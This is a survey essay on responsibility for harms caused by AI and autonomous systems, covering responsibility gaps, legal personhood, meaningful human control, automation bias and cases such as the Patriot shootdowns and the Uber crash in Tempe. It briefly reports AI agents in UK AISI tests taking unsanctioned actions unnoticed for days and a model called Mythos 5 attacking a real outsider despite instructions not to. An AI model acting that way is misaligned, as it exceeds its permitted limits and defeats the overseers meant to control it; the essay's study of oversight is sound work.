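People's readiness to blame machines matters for policy because a manufacturer or an army could take advantage of it. Kneer and Christen call this a serious threat and write that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems. But participants in their own study held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human. They still held him less responsible than the human pilot in the other version, so replacing that pilot with an AI left no human carrying as much blame as the pilot had.

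### Legal personhood

A legislature could make a machine a legal person without deciding whether it is a moral agent. Legal personhood is a set of rights and duties that the law attaches to something for a purpose. Companies have it, and New Zealand's Whanganui River has had it since 2017. The river's status recognises it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, without implying that it is conscious.

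*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes splitting up the rights and responsibilities of personhood and giving each kind of AI only those that solve a practical problem. An AI might be able to sign contracts and face sanctions, for example, but have no vote. The paper also treats moral personhood as a status that communities confer, though the legal proposal doesn't depend on this. The moral claim is much more contentious, because it makes it hard to say that a society that denied personhood to slaves was mistaken about them.

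An agent could earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victim has nobody to sue. Ships posed a similar problem when their owners were abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim if the owner doesn't appear. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or shut down its software.

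But a ship is valuable and nobody can copy it. An agent's software may be worth nothing at auction, and another copy could be running the next day, so a victim's compensation would depend on how much money the agent held. The law could require agents to carry insurance, but an agent without an owner may be the least likely to comply.

If an agent has an owner, making the agent a legal person could shield the owner from liability. Suppose a company gives a trading agent £10,000 and the agent causes £1 million of damage. If only the agent is liable, its victims lose at least £990,000, while the company keeps any profits it has already withdrawn. Lawmakers could prevent this by making the owner pay whatever the agent cannot, and by reserving separate liability for agents with no owner. Companies would then have a reason to make their agents look ownerless, so courts would need a way to trace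 who set an agent up and who receives its earnings.

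## Does machine autonomy leave harms for which nobody is responsible?

If a machine cannot deserve blame for a harm, it seems natural to blame the people who built it and used it. Some philosophers think that when the machine can learn, there may be nobody responsible, even if investigators have all the evidence. Such a responsibility gap is different from the difficulty of dividing blame among many people. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several of those involved had made mistakes. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, points out that the difficulty in that case was working out how much responsibility each person bore.

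### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Users of a more complicated machine learn from its instruction manual what it will do. This knowledge gives them control over the machine, and responsibility passes to them along with the control.

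A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the flow of passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the company misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The delay was not a sign of bad workmanship either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

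Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots*. He argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less sense it makes to hold its programmers or commander responsible for what it does. The surrendering soldiers in Kneer and Christen's experiment come from this paper. In the original, the aircraft bombs them deliberately and for its own reasons, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners.

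The two papers differ in detail, but their shared argument has four premises:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system chooses a harmful action, neither its designers nor its users had that control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Somebody ought to be responsible for such harms.

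The first three premises imply that nobody is responsible, and the fourth makes this a problem. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and must therefore change its moral practices and laws. Sparrow concludes that using fully autonomous weapons would be unethical, because killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin. (Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in every war. The objection is to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to answer for the deaths it causes.)

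Premise 2 applies to fewer machines than it may seem to. Many learned components, including the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues describe, do not change after training, so developers can at least test the version that people will use. Developers also know roughly how often their machines go wrong. Matthias considers this and replies that such statistics don't guarantee how a particular machine will behave. For example, if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, a particular lift still might not do so on a particular day. Much of the disagreement that follows is about whether a person must foresee the particular harm to be responsible for it, or only foresee that harms of that kind will happen.

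### Four kinds of gap, and the wish to punish

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI can also create gaps in other kinds of responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A driver and several firms contribute to a crash that none of them could have predicted or prevented |
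| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the people it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software diagnosed a disease |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a decision to citizens | A contractor will not disclose why its software made mistakes with welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | Someone who accepts a duty to prevent harm and is able to carry it out | A manager sincerely believes that users' privacy is not the company's concern |

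Only the first of these is the gap in the numbered argument. The others can arise even when the system doesn't learn. If a contractor keeps the rules of a benefits program secret, claimants can't understand its decisions, even though the rules are fixed. People can also close these gaps without finding someone to blame. A government can require disclosure in its contracts, and a hospital can buy software that shows the reasons for its outputs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a broader remedy, meaningful human control, which involves designing both the technology and the organisations around it so that people can understand and direct what happens.

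Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, instead separates compensation from punishment. Victims of robots may find it hard to sue for negligence if the maker could not have foreseen the harm, but they could still get compensation through strict liability or a public insurance fund. Punishment is harder to arrange. Danaher cites evidence that people in every known society punish wrongdoers, that they do so in experiments even when it leaves them worse off, and that they match the punishment to the wrongdoer's blame. If a robot kills someone and neither the robot nor its makers deserve punishment, people will still want to punish someone but will have no proper target, and they may pick a scapegoat.

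Danaher reserves retribution for people who intended a harm, were reckless or were grossly negligent. A retribution gap therefore arises more easily than a gap in moral responsibility. An engineer who was merely careless may deserve criticism but not retribution. The retribution gap is also partly psychological, because it depends on people's urge to punish. Kraaijeveld objects that this urge does not justify punishment.

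### Replies to the argument

Premise 2 seems to overlook that somebody did control whether to use the machine at all. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this choice to that of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it hit him, but she is responsible because she knowingly took the risk. Similarly, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot say when or where it will kill a civilian, but knows, or ought to know, that it might.

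Johannes Himmelreich also rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to settle who is responsible.

The comparison with epilepsy works because the driver's risk was unreasonable. A robotaxi passenger also knows that the car might hit a cyclist, but Waymo's crash record suggests that the passenger has probably made the safer choice, so it would be odd to blame them for a crash. The chapter does hold the user of a self-driving car responsible in such cases, arguing that people who take a risk accept responsibility for it. That seems too harsh, since everyone who drives, cycles or owns a dog takes some risk of hurting others. The reply therefore deals with reckless deployment, but not with harm from systems that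 people were right to deploy. As the chapter accepts, there may also be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the kind of consequences that followed.

Sven Nyholm attacks premise 2 differently, by denying that these machines act independently. A self-driving car pursues goals that people gave it, and the people supervising it can stop or change it. Nyholm treats this as a collaboration in which people are in charge, and looks for responsibility among them. This helps an investigator decide whom to question, but some supervisors are in charge only in name. In UK AISI's July 2026 tests, staff took three days to notice the agents' unsanctioned actions. If a supervisor could not have kept up with the system, the responsible person may be whoever designed the supervision, but only if that person was at fault.

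In reply to premise 1, Maximilian Kiener grants that there may be gaps, but argues that people can fill them by choosing to take responsibility, even after the harm has happened, much as they create obligations by making promises. For example, the head of a surgical department could undertake to answer to patients for whatever the department's robot does. The surgeon would take on answerability, a duty to respond to the people harmed, but not guilt, so there would still be nobody who deserved blame. It is also unclear what should happen if no one volunteers, or if a company persuades a junior employee to take responsibility.

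Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can extend to new technologies. People can demand explanations, criticise and correct, and they can direct some of these responses at the machine itself, which casts doubt on premise 3. This is plausible for correction, since engineers can retrain a system that behaves badly. But even with flexible practices, people may find in a particular case that nobody deserves blame for a death.

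Peter Königs challenges premise 4 by asking why a responsibility gap would be bad. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* develops a similar doubt by considering the purposes of holding people responsible. One purpose is to prevent the harm from happening again, which a programmer may be able to do by repairing the system. Another is to show that the victim mattered, which a funeral can do without anyone being punished.

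The argument about prevention is weaker than it looks, because the prospect of blame might have prevented the first death, whereas a programmer who repairs the fault afterwards may prevent only later ones. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that designers who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller draw a comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and note that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have long agreed on what counts as reasonable care for a bridge, whereas for AI this is still disputed. This is a good objection to complacency today, but it suggests that the problem could shrink. If regulators settle what reasonable care requires, more of the people who fall short of it will be blameworthy, and the remaining harms will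 look more like ordinary accidents. Matthias already accepts that nobody is to blame for some of those, and that society bears the loss when, for example, a remotely driven Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

### Who is responsible for what in a collision at sea

A gap in one kind of responsibility does not necessarily mean a gap in the others, so Porter and colleagues replace the question "Who is responsible?" with a statement to fill in, "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O." The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution, and the occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence.

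"Responsible" can have a causal, moral or legal sense, or a fourth sense, role-responsibility, which matters before anything goes wrong. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. A machine can have tasks but, on this account, not duties. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. A role that requires someone to take over instantly from a self-driving car, for example, is not achievable.

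Their worked example is an imaginary collision. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship remotely and sees that it is heading for another vessel. The connection then fails and the ship switches to autonomous operation. It is raining hard, and salt has built up on the cameras because nobody maintained them properly. The ship's neural network does not identify the other vessel in time, the ships collide, and several sailors die. The table applies the conditions for moral responsibility to some of the parties, on the assumption that the operator could still have warned the other crew.

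| Party | Decision or omission | Could they have done otherwise? | Could they have foreseen the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Sent no command to change course | No, the connection had failed | Yes |
| Remote operator | Did not warn the other crew | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's owner | Did not keep the cameras clean | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's manufacturer | Judged the collision-avoidance system safe to install | Probably | Depends on what its tests could have shown |

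The operator may be to blame for the missing warning, but not for the missing command. The owner is the clearest candidate for blame, but the sailors' families might sue someone else. Porter and colleagues suppose that a claim succeeds against the manufacturer, which supplied the whole ship as a product. They note that a fault in the cameras would be much easier to prove than a fault in the software. The manufacturer might therefore have to pay damages even though the owner seems more to blame.

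Separating the questions also helps to show when the wrong person has been blamed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but nobody charged Uber's self-driving division, despite well-documented engineering failures. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for the failure of a whole system. This is nearly the opposite of a responsibility gap and may be the more common injustice, since the person nearest the machine is usually easy to find.

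The method can still leave responsibility gaps. Suppose the owner had cleaned the cameras, and the network failed anyway because the other vessel lay at an odd angle behind a wave. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, the entry in the last column of the table would be "no" for both the owner and the manufacturer. Porter and colleagues write that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it can "simply evaporate". Under their own conditions, moral responsibility for this collision could evaporate, although a court might still make the manufacturer pay.

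### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present the gap as a mathematical necessity. They consider groups of people and AI agents that produce an outcome together, and ask whether anyone can divide responsibility among the members in a way that meets four axioms:

1. Attributability: a member gets a share only if it affected the outcome.
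2. Foreseeability bound: a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes both people and machines. The paper's hospital example has a three-member loop in which a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, a doctor reviews the recommended treatment, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic program. Each machine's autonomy score is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest score among the machines in such loops, and |C_min| is the number of members in the smallest loop.

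The proof is short. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by the first axiom only they can have a share. Each of them has to predict a machine that is partly unpredictable, so none can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, no share can then exceed 1 − Λ, and the total cannot exceed |C_min| × (1 − Λ). The fourth axiom requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

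Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. It rises because a longer loop has more members to share the responsibility. The hospital's score is 0.175, well below its threshold. A group of traders and trading agents with a smallest loop of three scores 0.621, just below its threshold of about 0.67. If its agents became more autonomous and the score rose to 0.70, the three members' shares could add up to at most 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, and at least a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody.

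### How much the theorem proves

The conflict between the second and fourth axioms has little to do with machines. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does kill a pedestrian. The foreseeability bound limits responsibility for a harm to its likelihood, so the driver's share is at most 0.1%. The pedestrian's share is even smaller, because the pedestrian had less reason to expect the harm. More than 99% of the responsibility is left over, although almost everyone would hold the driver fully responsible. In ordinary moral judgement, even a small chance of killing someone can be enough to make a person responsible if they had no good reason to take it.

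This example also contradicts the other half of Tibebu and Shemtaga's result, that a division satisfying all four axioms always exists below the threshold, and in any group without a feedback loop. Their proof assumes that the members' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, but in the drunk driver's case they add up to less than 0.002.

The main proof also wrongly assumes that an unpredictable machine makes every outcome unpredictable. If a trading group loses money on nine days out of ten, its supervisor can expect a loss on a given day with 90% probability without being able to predict a single trade. The bound of 1 − Λ leaves out how common the outcome is to begin with. The proof also gives no share of responsibility to anyone outside the loop, which excludes the manager who decided to put the system into use, even though the reply about deployment focuses on that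 manager.

Tibebu and Shemtaga report that simulations of 3,000 artificial groups matched the theorem perfectly. But they calculated the unallocated responsibility with the theorem's own formula, so a mismatch could hardly have occurred. They acknowledge that the simulations test the model's consistency and not whether it describes real systems.

Under some formal definitions of responsibility, feedback loops do not create a gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) counts someone as responsible for a harm if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen. Suppose two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A dumps its pollutant, and then B, knowing this, dumps too. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because B might have dumped anyway. B could not have saved them, because A had already dumped.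 So neither is responsible for the deaths. But if A had held back, B alone would have decided whether the fish lived, and B would have been responsible if they died. A could therefore have guaranteed that there would be no gap, so A is responsible for the gap.

Jiang and Naumov prove that if each member of a group acts once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible at some such level. They cite an earlier result showing that the same holds when members act repeatedly, though it may take many more levels. For example, a conference chair who assigns nobody to review a paper is responsible for there being no reviewer to blame. Similarly, a company that sets a team of agents to work without assigning anyone to watch them is responsible for there being no supervisor to blame. But this definition of responsibility ignores whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, so it does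 not answer Matthias.

The drunk driver example shows that the second and fourth axioms cannot both hold in general, and which one to give up depends on what the shares are for. If the shares determine who pays compensation, it makes sense to keep completeness, so that the victim recovers the whole loss, and drop the foreseeability bound. Strict liability does this. Suppose the law makes the operator of a system pay for all the harm the system causes. If the operator is a member of the loop and affected the outcome, attributability holds. The operator's share is 1 and everyone else's is 0, so non-vacuity and completeness also hold. These three axioms hold at any level of autonomy, because the operator's share no longer depends on what the operator could foresee.

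If the shares measure blame, completeness is the condition to drop. Blame should depend on what people could have foreseen, though the theorem's limit is too crude a test of that, and the blame for every accident need not add up to a fixed amount. Strict liability can still compensate people injured by an unpredictable machine, but it does not close Danaher's retribution gap, because an operator who pays without being at fault does not deserve punishment.

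## What does human control require, and do people supply it?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend meaningful human control as a remedy for responsibility gaps. The idea began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments wanted people to stay in charge of decisions to kill, but they had not agreed on what being in charge involves. Philosophers have since proposed an account of it. Psychologists have studied how well people supervise machines, and many of their results are discouraging.

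### In, on and off the loop

The usual scheme describes human control by a person's place in the machine's "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) explains how it applies to weapons. A person in the loop approves each attack. A person on the loop supervises, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. A person off the loop sets the task, and the weapon finds and attacks targets without them. The scheme also fits civilian machines. A user is in the loop if a software agent asks before every payment, a safety driver who watches a test car and can brake is on the loop, and a robotaxi passenger who only chooses the destination is off the loop.

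This describes where the person is, but not what she can do there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that an operator may have too little information to do more than press a button whenever a light comes on. She may also be able to stop the machine without understanding what it can and cannot do. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that the operator rarely has time to understand the whole situation, since armies use these systems because people take too long to do so. Bode warns that such a person may be "ornamental", there to reassure everyone else.

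### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful control, adapted from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. In the adapted version, the process includes the machine, its operators and the rules they work under.

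The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that has never hit a child because no child ever came near it does not track the reason for sparing children.

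The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person must understand both, so the condition isn't met if the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

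A driverless taxi can meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want such cars to track the traffic laws and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not each driver's private interpretation of them. Waymo's cars failed to track one of those laws when they drove past stopped school buses. The passenger can't satisfy the tracing condition and doesn't need to, because a safety manager could satisfy it if she knows where the car performs badly and has the authority to keep it out of those places.

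A missile-defence battery is a harder case. Its commanders want to destroy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, so tracking requires that the battery would hold fire if the object on its radar were a friendly jet. A computer that goes by speed and flight path alone responds to how the object flies rather than whose it is. Tracing requires an officer who knows how often the computer misidentifies objects and accepts responsibility for relying on it.

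A system can meet the conditions for meaningful human control without being good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why she is culpable.

### Can anyone measure control?

The two conditions do not specify how responsive a system must be, or to whom. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) notes that they also leave "understanding" vague, since it could mean knowing how a system usually behaves or knowing its inner logic. Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons do not always favour one option. If two job applicants have different strengths and neither is better overall, a hiring program could recommend either, and an inspector can't test the program by asking whether it chose the right applicant.

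Engineers and philosophers have tried to make tracking more precise. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to turn it into design requirements for cars that people drive only some of the time, such as a Tesla on Autopilot. They separate immediate reasons, such as the need to brake now, from more distant ones, such as the plan to get home safely. A car can respond perfectly to immediate reasons and still neglect distant ones. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which depends on how closely a car's behaviour varies with its controller's reasons.

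This suggests testing a system by changing one reason and seeing whether its behaviour changes. UK AISI's replays of the July 2026 attack did this without using the term, and Mythos 5 failed to track the fact that its target was a real outsider. Nobody knows how to combine such results into a single measure of control, but designers can test the reasons they care about most.

### How people treat a machine's advice

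Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens human control even when a person can reject that output. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator with a warning system that falsely reported an engine fire. Pilots shut the engine down even though the other instruments looked normal, and about two-thirds later remembered another sign of fire that the simulator had never shown.

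*Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this an error of commission, in which people follow bad advice. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem that the machine did not flag. In another experiment by Skitka's team, students with an automated aid caught 59% of the events it missed, while students without the aid caught 97% of those same events.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% as familiarity rose, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that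 a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The study counts a switch to the right answer the same as a switch to the wrong one, so it measures reliance rather than over-reliance. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

Studies of doctors examine good and bad advice separately. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

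| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given error-free ones (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). But no group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

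Programmers seem to have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily noticed a fault when a test visibly failed, but when the tests passed they often missed it and remained confident. Some misread evidence of the fault that they could see.

Automation bias may be weaker at work than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to take care, while the other four all tested experts on tasks that suited their jobs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that evidence on time pressure is also mixed.

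### What reduces the bias

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable its advice probably was. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic-light ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors may have improved because they had a second opinion rather than because they were more careful.

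Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, as *Trusting the Tool* notes, but then the person must do the whole job herself, which removes much of the reason for having the machine. Explanations are less dependable, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. They help most when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch.

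The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Even on this simple task, they were less likely to correct a mistake if correcting it took extra work. Designers should therefore expect more approvals if approving takes one click and rejecting requires filling in a form.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its two crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* found that the battery had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that the soldiers followed their computer's recommendation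 to fire, believing they were defending themselves.

Much had gone wrong before the soldiers had to decide. The Tornado's identification equipment was not working, but FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it appeared normal to the crew. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which here meant working without its usual communications links, not firing by itself. Its soldiers therefore had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have had. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

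On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the system had again identified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. In the defence analyst Paul Scharre's account, the operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile and received an order to make their launchers ready. They thought they still had to decide whether to fire, but the system was set to fire automatically and launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had made the decision themselves, on bad information.

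Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause and that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence. Horowitz and Kahn also point to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. *Machine Failing* (2024) points to an earlier cause, a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. Similar mistakes still happen. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, an American warship mistook an American jet for a missile in December 2024 and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely.

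### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph. The software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians away from a marked crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking.

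The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to catch such failures. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Her lawyers later said she had been checking work messages on another device. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

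In March 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that the nearest operator tends to be blamed unless organisations assign responsibility to particular roles in advance.

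Tempe fits Elish's idea in that prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. It fits less well in that Vasquez did have some control, since a driver watching the road would probably have seen Herzberg in time to brake. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, monitoring a machine for hours when it seldom needs help. Kozlovski makes the related point that a company does not achieve tracing simply by naming the safety driver as the responsible person, and must also give her the training and practical means to do the job. Vasquez may therefore have deserved some blame, and the injustice was mainly that nobody at Uber faced charges for the company's share.

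The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had much less control than Vasquez, yet the British inquiry attributed the accident largely to the Patriot's criteria, rules and training. One difference is that the soldiers followed their rules, while Uber's rules banned drivers from using phones. Two cases can't show how common moral crumple zones are, but they suggest that an operator who has broken a rule is especially easy to blame.

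### Agency spread across people and machines

Bode argues that agency in a decision like the one to fire on the Tornado is distributed. It arises from the interaction between people and machines, so it is a mistake to ask which of them made the decision. Bode adds that agency varies along a spectrum, and that some ways of working leave more room for human judgement than others. *Who acts?* (2026), a conference paper on military AI, likewise treats agency as something that people and AI systems jointly produce.

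This describes the Patriot battery well. The soldiers chose to fire, but the computer's label had largely determined what they thought they were choosing to do. The description also counts against a common military plan of giving machines the tasks they do best and leaving the rest to people. Bode notes that adding a machine changes the person's task and creates new weaknesses, such as lapses of attention.

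Distributed agency does not imply distributed blame, because the computer helped to produce the decision but could not be held accountable for it. An investigator can use the idea of distributed agency to decide what to examine, such as what the screen showed and how the army trained the crew. She can then apply the usual conditions for responsibility to the people involved.

### Oversight before the action

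*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people do much of the work of overseeing software agents before the agent starts. In its example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. She would save little time if she approved every reply, but she could miss important problems if she only looked at weekly totals. For instance, the agent may decline some meetings. Each refusal may be reasonable, but over a week the agent may turn away mostly her own students, because they tend to ask at short notice.

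She would instead write what Baum and colleagues call a "normative agenda". It states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must stop and ask her. She inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. After finding that the agent had declined students, she might add that supervision takes priority over interviews with journalists. The agenda is a way to make the agent track her more distant reasons, and software limits around the agent help enforce it.

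Baum and colleagues also hold that she must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. In Kiener's earlier proposal, people volunteer for this duty, whereas Baum and colleagues hold that it comes with the role.

The method depends on the agent following the agenda. In UK AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when told not to, so something outside the model needs to enforce written rules. Inspection also has limits, because an agent handling 30 messages an hour makes 1,200 decisions in a 40-hour week, and most of them will look fine. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed faults in these conditions. The research leader would do better to search the log for patterns, such as who gets declined, than to read it from top to bottom.

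### Which form of control is realistic

American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but neither phrase specifies which form of control a designer should choose. The choice depends mostly on how fast the system acts and how many decisions it makes.

| Form of control | Realistic when | Unrealistic when |
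|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Actions are few and easy to check | Requests arrive faster than a person can examine them |
| Supervise with a veto | Trouble develops slowly and the person has her own source of information | Errors are rare and take seconds to do harm |
| Set the task and its limits | Conditions are predictable and something other than the machine's own judgement enforces the limits | The machine is likely to meet situations that nobody planned for |

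Requiring human approval works well for a large payment or the deletion of a database, but badly for routine steps, because people get used to saying yes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic regard this "approval fatigue" as a central weakness. It also cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users seem to be moving from approving actions to supervising agents, though the data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

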